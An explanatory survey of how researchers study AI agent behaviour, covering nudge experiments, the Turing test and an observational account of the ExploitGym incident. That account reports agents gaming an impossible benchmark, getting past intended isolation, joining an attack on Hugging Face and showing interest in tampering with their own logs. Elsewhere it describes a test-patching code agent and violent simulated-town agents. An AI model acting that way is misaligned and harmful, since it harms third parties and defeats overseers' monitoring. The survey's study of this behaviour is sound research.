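In the last version, A is the default option, which the agent gets unless it declines. If every £5 shifts the choice by 15 percentage points, the default is worth as much as a £10 discount. The shop could raise A's price to £40, put it in the basket and still sell it half the time. Unless the default is a sign of quality, the customer would be paying £10 more without getting anything extra.

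A default is a common kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choices without removing any of them.

### Altered web pages

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how AI agents choose products on a realistic shopping site. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts each page before it reaches the agent and changes a price or adds a line of text under the product's name. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials.

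They wrote ten lines of text, such as "This product is a best seller!" Two were warnings, which they counted in favour of the other product. In the original trials, the two products differed somewhat in price and rating. A second set of trials used pairs with equal ratings, and in a third set the software made the prices equal too. Thirty people each made 50 of the original choices.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product:

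| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line | Added line, equal ratings and prices | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
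| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 |

Many of the models seem to have compared ratings first, then prices if the ratings were equal, and followed the added line if both were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always took the product it saw first. Once a product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut had only a modest effect, so the £10 calculation for the kettles would not work for these agents.

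Following the added line can be reasonable. The most effective line named the product as Wirecutter's top pick, and a review site's recommendation is a sensible way to break a tie. The response to "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is better evidence of indiscriminate choice. In the original trials, the offer shifted choices by about 42 points for goods such as cheese and deodorant, and by 37 for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, even though few people need two of those.

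The instruction to buy the "best" product also left the agents to guess what the customer wanted. Adding that the customer did not trust experts had almost no effect. When the prompt instead said that the customer valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed those recommendations almost every time and largely ignored price and rating.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people. Across the features in the original trials, the effect averaged about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. But the effects of rating, price and order on people were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and no people took the trials with equal ratings, where some of the largest effects on agents appeared.

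The human figure is also an average over 30 individuals, while each model is more like one person choosing repeatedly. If half of the people always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, each would be extremely sensitive to price, but the average effect would be zero. Analysing each person's 50 choices separately would show how much this averaging matters. The average still matters to a shop, because customers who all use the same model will tend to shift in the same direction. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh study changes to product listings that influence agents without making the choice materially worse for people. A human customer might never notice these changes.

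### A game with hidden prizes

On a shopping site, it is often unclear which choice is right. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, therefore used a game in which every choice has a known value. The player picks one of several baskets. The player knows what each type of prize is worth but has to pay, usually 2 points a time, to see how many of that type a basket contains. Here is a small example with all the numbers visible:

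| | Worth | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize A | 25 points | 4 | 6 |
| Prize B | 5 points | 9 | 3 |
| Total value | | 145 points | 165 points |

The game offers a default, which is the basket with the most prizes regardless of their value. Here the default is basket 1, which earns the player 145 points. A player who spends 4 points to see both numbers for prize A will probably choose basket 2 and earn 161. Accepting the default is more sensible when the prizes are worth similar amounts.

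The 2025 paper covered eight models. The journal version, Cherep, Maes and Singh's *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), covered 14 and changed "hypersensitive" to "sensitive" in the title. When the game offered a basket as the default, people picked it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when the same basket was not offered as the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini picked the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

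Another version tested whether players followed a nudge only when it was useful. Looking at one type of prize cost 1 point, while looking at the others cost 3. People looked at the discounted prize first 94 per cent of the time when it was the most valuable one and 57 per cent of the time when it wasn't, so they were weighing the discount against the value of the information. When the discounted prize wasn't the most valuable, Gemini 1.5 Pro still looked at it first every time, and GPT-4o did so 83 per cent of the time.

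More reasoning made agents less likely to accept the default. GPT-5 chose the default 99 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did, but cost roughly 100 times as much. A company that limits reasoning to save money may therefore get an agent that is easier to steer.

### The same result by different routes

When the default was offered, people earned 175 points on average and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored in this range because it almost always accepted the default, which was usually good. Without a default, it earned 146 points, compared with 161 for people and 150 for choosing at random.

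When different processes lead to the same result, scientists call it equifinality. In *Position*, the paper with the example of the two negotiators, Cherep, Singh and Maes use this idea to define a behavioural test. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. M is the score that a policy gets, and φ is the property a researcher cares about, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two policies exist for which:

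M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

A behavioural test is a further measure, B, which the researcher derives from the agents' actions and which tells such policies apart:

if φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), then B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

Their first example is a pair of agents that repair faulty code. One writes in the expected answers for the failing tests, and the other corrects the underlying fault. Suppose the code treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and the tests check 1900, 2000 and 2024. The patching agent adds a line that makes 1900 an exception. The repairing agent adds the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Both versions pass every test, so M is the same, but only the repaired code gets 2100 right. A researcher could also compare the edits themselves.

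The definition requires two agents with the same B to have the same property, but it also allows agents with different Bs to share that property. For example, two equally good repairs can differ in length. A good test also has to ignore irrelevant differences, because a complete record of every keystroke could satisfy the definition and still be useless to someone who did not know which differences mattered.

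### Inferring a strategy from a sequence of actions

In process tracing, researchers infer an agent's strategy from the order of its actions. A maximiser compares all the options and takes the best, while a satisficer takes the first one that is good enough.

Suppose five baskets contain 4, 7, 5, 6 and 3 of the most valuable prize, and a satisficer accepts any basket with at least 7. The maximiser looks at all five, loses 10 points and takes the second basket. The satisficer looks at two, loses 4 points and takes the same basket. If the first basket had contained 8, the satisficer would have stopped after one look, while the maximiser would still have looked at all five. A researcher can therefore tell them apart over many games by checking whether the number of looks depends on what the player has found.

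Real agents may fit neither strategy. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered entire rows or columns, which resembles maximising, but it spent so much on looking that it earned only 143 points when there was no default. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without looking at anything, whereas a satisficer looks until it finds a basket that is good enough.

Written reasoning is another possible trace of how an agent chooses. In the shopping study, the reasons agents mentioned broadly agreed with the effects on their choices. The researchers still trusted the choices more, because an agent's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

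### Psychology experiments in a browser

Researchers often give psychology experiments to language models as written questions. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead had agents do ten experiments in a web browser, much as online participants do. The agents had to read instructions, look at images and press keys or buttons for 16 to 200 trials. Each of four inexpensive models did every experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions.

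Only 167 sessions passed all the checks for completion. In 191 of the others, the agent declared the task finished before the experiment had ended. Finishing does not indicate intelligence, since a program that pressed random keys completed every session. But researchers could not have discovered these agents' tendency to stop early by asking a single written question.

The researchers also looked for patterns that people reliably show in each experiment. They separated capacities, which are needed to perform well, from biases, which are not. In a foraging task, for example, a player should stay longer in one place when moving on carries a high penalty. None of the 32 sessions with enough data showed this capacity. In moral dilemmas, every session with enough data showed a preference for saving more people. The researchers class this preference as a bias because there is no agreed standard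 for the right choice. Overall, the agents reproduced 31 per cent of the capacities and 66 per cent of the biases, a difference that a single score for resemblance to people would not show.

Some failures came from the set-up. For example, one experiment requires players to judge how dots move, but the agents received still screenshots. No people have done these versions of the experiments, so the human figures come from the original studies. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished more of the work and showed more of the human patterns, but it did each experiment only once. One session is weak evidence, because in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the score for human patterns was zero in some sessions and above zero in others.

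### Living with earlier choices

In a common written version of an experiment, the model is given a participant's choices so far and predicts the next one. The next question follows from the participant's choice even if the model predicted a different one, so the model never sees the results of its own choices.

In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned 25 psychological tasks into text-based environments that respond to the agent's actions. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash with five kinds of memory, from none to a full record. For four tasks, they also made DeepSeek and Qwen follow a fixed sequence of human-like choices. The agents would have chosen differently 43 to 53 per cent of the time. In a two-stage planning task, agents that made their own choices faced different second-stage options in two thirds of rounds, so the fixed sequence mostly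 tested them in situations they would not have reached by themselves.

An agent's choices may also lead to situations that no participant reached, which leaves no human choice to compare with the agent's. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network for each task to predict what people would do. An agent's score was the average logarithm of the probabilities that the network gave to the agent's choices.

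This score can reward repetition. Suppose people answer "no match" 80 per cent of the time in a memory task, whatever they have just seen. An agent that always answers "no match" scores ln 0.8 = −0.22. An agent that answers exactly as people do scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, which is worse. Real data showed the same problem, as constant "no match" answers would have scored −0.249 and people scored −0.458. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which LEVANTE-bench also used, avoids this problem. It is 0.22 for the repetitive agent in the example and 0 for the one that matches people.

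Cao and colleagues found that memory improved the agents' scores mainly by making their choices more predictable. In the planning task, GPT-5.6 Luna with a full record scored higher than people did, but it repeated its first choice 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for simulated people. Each choice was plausible by itself, but the sequence was unlike human behaviour. The networks may also predict badly in situations that people rarely reach, and the researchers suggest checking this by asking people to continue from the agents' histories.

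### Outcome scores and internal mechanisms

Developers who prefer outcome scores can answer that users want good results, however an agent gets them. Cherep, Singh and Maes accept in *Position* that competition on such scores has also driven much of the progress in AI. If a score misses something important, developers can add another. Checking the year 2100, for instance, is just a better test of the results.

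This reply is fair and applies to many behavioural tests. But researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can add the test that exposes it, and examining the agent's actions is a good way to find one. Knowing the agent's strategy also helps predict results when conditions change. For example, anyone who had noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always accepted the default could have predicted that it would do badly without one.

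Researchers who study internal mechanisms also object that two agents can behave identically in every test but work differently inside, so they may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Choice experiments cannot rule this out. Cherep, Singh and Maes see the two methods as complementary, since researchers can use behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal analysis to look for its cause. They add that findings about a model's internal parts are hard to turn into general predictions of its behaviour in new surroundings.

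Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in a paper published by the US Federal Reserve, combined both methods. They first estimated models' aversion to inequality from their choices in games about dividing money, using the formula with which Hughes and colleagues had trained agents. They then changed the models' internal activity, which shifted the choices towards higher payoffs. This is evidence that the activity can affect the choice, but the models may not normally rely on it when they choose an equal split.

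## Observing agents in open settings

In an experiment, an agent can only do what the experimenter has allowed for. To find out what agents do in unplanned situations, researchers have to watch them or read the records afterwards. Ethologists have studied wild animals this way for about a century, and their methods transfer fairly well to artificial agents.

### Recording behaviour

An ethologist starts with an ethogram, a list of behaviours defined so that other people can recognise them. "Runs at another bird and pecks it" is a better entry than "is aggressive", which is already an interpretation. For software agents, "is helpful" might become "sends information to an agent that asked for it".

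The observer also decides in advance whom to watch and when. Someone who writes down whatever looks interesting will record many fights and very little resting. Jeanne Altmann compared sampling methods in 1974. In focal sampling, the observer follows one animal for a fixed time and records everything it does. In scan sampling, the observer notes at regular intervals what every animal is doing. An observer can also watch a whole group for one rare behaviour, but has to record the total watching time to calculate a rate.

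Two observers then code some of the same material separately. The share of cases on which they agree can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers each read 100 transcripts. These are invented results for a common behaviour and a rare one:

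| | Both see it | Only A sees it | Only B sees it | Neither sees it | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 40 | 4 | 4 | 52 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Gives up its own task | 2 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 |

In the second row, each observer says "yes" 6 per cent of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 per cent of cases and "no" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36 per cent, a total of 88.72 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29. The observers agree on 92 transcripts, but on only two of the ten in which either saw the behaviour.

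A high kappa shows that the observers apply a definition in the same way, not that the definition is a good one.

### Tinbergen's questions for machines

In 1963, Tinbergen posed four questions about behaviour, each calling for a different kind of explanation. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues adapted them to machines. They argued that the study of machine behaviour should not be left to the engineers who build the machines, and that it should cover single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people.

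| Question | Why does a robin sing? | Why might an agent give up its own task? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Longer days change its hormones | Something in its instructions or messages prompts the choice |
| Development | It heard adults sing when it was young | Its training rewarded cooperation |
| Function | Song attracts mates and keeps rivals away | Other agents gain information, and companies want agents that work in teams |
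| Evolution | Its ancestors sang | Developers reused data and methods from earlier models |

For machines, the question of function includes the interests of the people who build and use them, and the question of evolution includes the copying of code and designs. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, even if a researcher knew that training had rewarded cooperation, they would still need to find out which messages trigger it.

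### Agents that gave up their own chances

The last column of the table describes a real case. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Because of a mistake, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they found each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

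In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

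Some agents ran what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which could make an agent fail its own task but would give the others useful information. METR found many examples but gives no total, so nobody can say how common they were. The individual cases also differ:

- An agent with little computing budget left agreed to a test that might end its run. Its transcript stops immediately afterwards.
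- An agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned that its own "utility" might already be near zero. METR could not determine what happened next.
- An agent promised to run a test and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another told it that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds. It seems to have agreed, but METR did not confirm that it ran the test.
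- An agent that had proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

"Sacrifice" normally means knowingly giving up something valuable for someone else. Both the agents and news reports used the word, but many of the volunteers believed that they had already lost. They had seen the hidden code by an unauthorised route and expected the scoring system to disqualify them for it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so they unknowingly gave up a real chance to pass by submitting the code.

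The instructions told agents how to do their own tasks, and one agent noted that its task did not tell it to help others. But on the message board, agents received requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that training agents for a shared reward could produce this behaviour, though its author only believes that OpenAI trained the model this way. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin adds that the agents may have been too agreeable to resist pressure, or may have picked up patterns of self-sacrifice from human writing.

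An experiment could separate some of these explanations. An agent in a sealed simulation would get the option of running a test that ends its own task and helps the others. The table shows when each explanation predicts that it will volunteer:

| Explanation | Good chance of passing, nobody asks | No chance of passing, nobody asks | Good chance of passing, others insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It puts the group first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
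| It helps when it has nothing to lose | No | Yes | No |
| It gives in to pressure | No | No | Yes |

As a control, the experimenter could tell some agents that nobody will be able to read the result. An agent that volunteers in order to help should then stop volunteering. A developer could test the role of training by running the experiment on the same model before and after it learns to work in groups.

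### Simulated towns

Researchers can also build an open setting and leave the agents in it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 places, where ten language-model agents could talk, trade, vote on rules and use over 120 tools. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. Four versions of the town each used a single model, and a fifth used a mixture. All five had the same ten roles and the same rules against violence, theft and arson, and ran for 15 simulated days.

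| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium |

This study counts each successful use of the tool for punching, stealing or arson as a "crime". Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* reports 183 crimes in the Grok town, where every agent was dead within four days, and two in the GPT-5-mini town. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), a machine-written summary, credits Claude and Gemini with keeping order. This is wrong about Gemini, whose town had more crimes than Grok's, although over 15 days instead of four.

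"Societal collapse" also suggests that violence destroyed the Grok town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied the published logs and concluded that the agents appear to have died from lack of energy. Some still had credits they could have spent on recharging. The GPT-5-mini agents also neglected to keep themselves alive and died within a week, with almost no violence. A simple control would be to put one agent in the town alone, because if it also forgets to recharge, the problem is not social.

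It is unclear how much the results reflect the models and how much they reflect chance. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each set-up several times with similar overall outcomes, but they don't say how many times, and they show one run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe that study as having one run per model. They rebuilt the town on a smaller scale with a newer Grok model, mainly to study how to enforce rules. In their three runs with identical rules and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

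The prompts mattered too. In a later set of 26 runs of the rebuilt town, one agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile, taken from the original study, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions "physical confrontations". Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* repeats the makers' explanation that the agents had time to evolve distinct personalities, but Anchor's instructions called for conflict from the start.

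The profile cannot fully explain the crimes, since the Claude agents had the same set of roles and committed none. To measure how much it contributed, an experimenter could run each model several times, deleting the profile's lines about conflict in some runs and giving them to a different agent in others. If the crimes stop when the lines are deleted, and the agent given the lines commits them instead, the agents were mostly following instructions.

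Akkil and colleagues also suggest that agents in the mixed town may have developed some restraint, because the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. But seven of the ten agents died. If each agent commits two crimes a day, ten agents add 20 crimes a day to the total and three add 6, so the total would rise more slowly even if no agent's behaviour changed. Crimes per surviving agent per day would be a better measure. Rotating the models between roles would also help, since a model may behave differently in the mixed town because of its assigned roles there.

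### A social network for agents

Separating what agents do from what people tell them to do is even harder on a public site. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion and complain about their owners. But people set up the agents, wrote their instructions and could tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

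A thousand similar posts could therefore come from a dozen people, so a researcher should count owners as well as accounts. Calling the forum a society also assumes that the agents influence each other. To test this, researchers could run private copies of the forum with known models and recorded instructions. Owners could message their agents in some copies but not in others. In a third group, each agent would see old posts from another copy instead of replies to its own. If the same religion appears in the third group, the agents did not need each other to invent it.

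### Unplanned and rare behaviour

The message board in the OpenAI case shows what an experiment might have missed. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. About eight hours after that, a third agent set up an inbox, and within minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the design. Ethologists also distinguish invention from copying when a new habit spreads through a group of animals.

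Observation can also reveal rare behaviour that a small experiment would probably miss. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did. If five in 1,300 agents consider this, an experiment with 50 agents has an 82 per cent chance of containing no case.

Open settings also place demands on agents that simple games leave out. Anthropic has found that agents work together efficiently when they use each other like tools, but have trouble when they deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. METR saw both good and bad coordination between such peers. One agent took over a job from a teammate that had stopped responding, but only after announcing a countdown and waiting for objections. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

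OpenAI chose the transcripts that METR read, mostly by searching for agents that had used the message board. These transcripts are good evidence of what agents did once they had found each other, but not of how often agents in general would behave this way.

### Language models as observers

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious file change a harmless-looking description. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that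 the model had misled the investigators.

The estimates also depended heavily on definitions. METR estimates that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of cheating.

Researchers can check a model's coding in much the same way as a human observer's:

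1. **Agree on the definitions first.** Two people code a random sample separately. If their kappa is low, the definition needs work before a model uses it.
2. **Read what the model flagged.** When METR searched for agents that considered alerting humans, the model flagged ten cases, and at least four were false alarms.
3. **Read what it did not flag.** This is the only way to estimate how much it misses. Even if people read 100 unflagged transcripts and find nothing, up to about 3 per cent of the rest could still contain the behaviour, or nearly 40 out of 1,300.
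4. **Plant known examples.** For rare behaviour, researchers can insert transcripts that contain it and count how many the model finds.
5. **Compare with other records.** Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for lies in the simulated towns, then checked each one against the logs. If an agent said it had no credits, for instance, they looked up its balance. This removes false alarms but does not find missed lies.

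A second model can serve as another observer, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, which would give a high kappa for wrong answers.

Motives are harder to code than actions. METR had its model go through the reasoning of 100 agents and tag the reasons they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face. It tagged 97 with an interest in how the scoring worked, 25 with an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 with helping their peers. An agent could have several tags, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. It would be safer to code what each agent had just read and what it did next, and have a different coder judge the motive. Researchers could then see whether agents tagged as helping their peers had usually just received a request.

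## Whether behaviour alone can show intelligence

METR could read what the agents wrote but often could not tell why they acted as they did. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed setting such hidden reasons aside and judging a machine by its conversation alone. The Turing test is still the best-known behavioural test of machine intelligence, and language models have passed controlled versions of it.

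### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, so the judge has to rely on the conversation. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

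An intelligent machine could fail the Turing test. Turing noted that a person pretending to be a machine would soon be given away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might be just as bad at pretending to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that a machine unwilling to lie would lose as soon as the judge asked if it was a machine. Failing is therefore weak evidence against intelligence, and the debate has mostly been about what passing would show.

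Some programs seemed to pass the Turing test long before language models existed. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991 and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014, but according to the encyclopedia, these trials were very small.

### Controlled trials

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) began with a simpler version of the test, in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, which the researchers counted as a pass. But judges took real people for humans 67 per cent of the time, so they could tell the difference to some extent. In this version, a judge who calls nearly everyone human will push any program's score above 50 per cent.

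In Turing's original game, the judge chooses between two partners. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. On a split screen, the judge messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. Each participant judged four rounds and was the human partner in four others.

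The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later trial, 205 online workers played for a full 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

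The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human:

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
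| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A system passes if its figure is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is weak because judges who guessed or paid no attention would let every system pass. The control is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, such as asking for more about your father if you mention him. Judges usually recognised it as a program, so they were paying enough attention to spot a weak one.

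With the persona prompt, all three models passed, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games overall. This was above the 30 per cent required by Turing's prediction, but it did not reliably meet the stricter standard. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

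The longer trial answers the objection that five minutes is too short, but only for tests of up to 15 minutes. It does not show how the models would do against experts, or against practised judges with a reason to care about being right. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference to judges' accuracy.

### What the judges were measuring

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, poetry and sums. In the five-minute trials, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave most often for their choices were the style of writing and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

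Judges who took a lack of knowledge as a sign of being human were often right. Turing had foreseen this and suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

The effect of the persona prompt is the clearest evidence that the test has weak construct validity as a measure of intelligence. The prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent, although the model itself did not change. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot fully explain the result, since the model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the judge. This is a fair point, and keeping up a conversation for 15 minutes does take some ability. Giving the human partners the persona instructions as well would show how much of the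 models' advantage came from the character they played.

A score of 73 per cent is also odd in a test of whether people can tell two things apart. A judge who knew the pattern could name the less convincing partner as the human and be right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen point out that some people would also beat other people in this test. They conclude that it measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, an idea that may change as people get used to machines.

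The kind of judge matters too. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of these judges kept to friendly conversation. The most accurate ones typed something strange or told their partner to ignore its instructions, although they may have been better judges whatever they typed.

### A machine that looks up its replies

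Better judges would not answer the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that a machine could pass any such test without being intelligent. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes the machine like this:

1. There are only so many sentences that people can type in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they could write what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
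3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
4. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on for an hour.

Block imagines a machine that has a sensible reply to anything a judge could say. But it only looks its replies up, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, even a perfect ability to hold a conversation does not guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

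Block's machine poses a harder problem than equifinality. A researcher can usually tell apart two agents with the same score by giving them another test, but no hour-long conversation would distinguish Block's machine from Aunt Bertha.

Block argues that a machine that learned and solved problems for itself would have its own intelligence, so he rejects the objection that any program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. But a programmer thought of every joke in the table. Block compares the machine that uses the table to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but they would be no evidence that this player was good at chess.

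### The size of the table

The table could never exist, because there are far more possible hour-long conversations than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

A smaller table would store just one reply to each thing the judge might say. In the five-minute trials, a typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. By the same estimate, the judge's side could go in (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ different ways. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per reply, the table would need the atoms of ten billion Earths.

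Block accepts that the machine may be too large to be physically possible, but thinks this does not matter, because he is arguing against the claim that intelligence is by definition the ability to converse sensibly. Under that definition, an unintelligent machine with this ability would be a contradiction, but Block's machine involves no contradiction.

Block also suggests, less convincingly, that a smaller table with some tricks added might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. If the tricks were good enough to fill nearly all the gaps, it would no longer be obvious that the machine was unintelligent.

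Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that a lookup table that passes the test is logically possible. He argues that, under weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing can still be statistical proof that a machine is not using one. Suppose a machine stored replies for 10⁸⁰ different conversations, about one per atom in the observable universe. A judge who sends ten messages, each picked at random from 10¹⁵ sentences, could produce 10¹⁵⁰ different sequences. The chance that the machine has stored replies for the judge's sequence is 1 in 10⁷⁰, so if it answers sensibly, it is almost certainly doing more than looking up replies.

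But real judges don't pick their messages at random. "How was your day?" is predictable, and a language model has learned from many answers to it. The proof is therefore weaker when the questions are easier to predict, and the small talk in most of the trials did little to rule out memorised replies. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that passing is not enough to establish intelligence.

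### Behaviour as evidence for other minds

Block's argument is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence as passing a test, but much less of one for researchers who treat a pass as evidence of intelligence. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* discusses the philosopher James Moor's version of the evidence view, in which poor performances in later games can outweigh an early success.

Turing argued that we also judge each other by behaviour. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. In practice, Turing wrote, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

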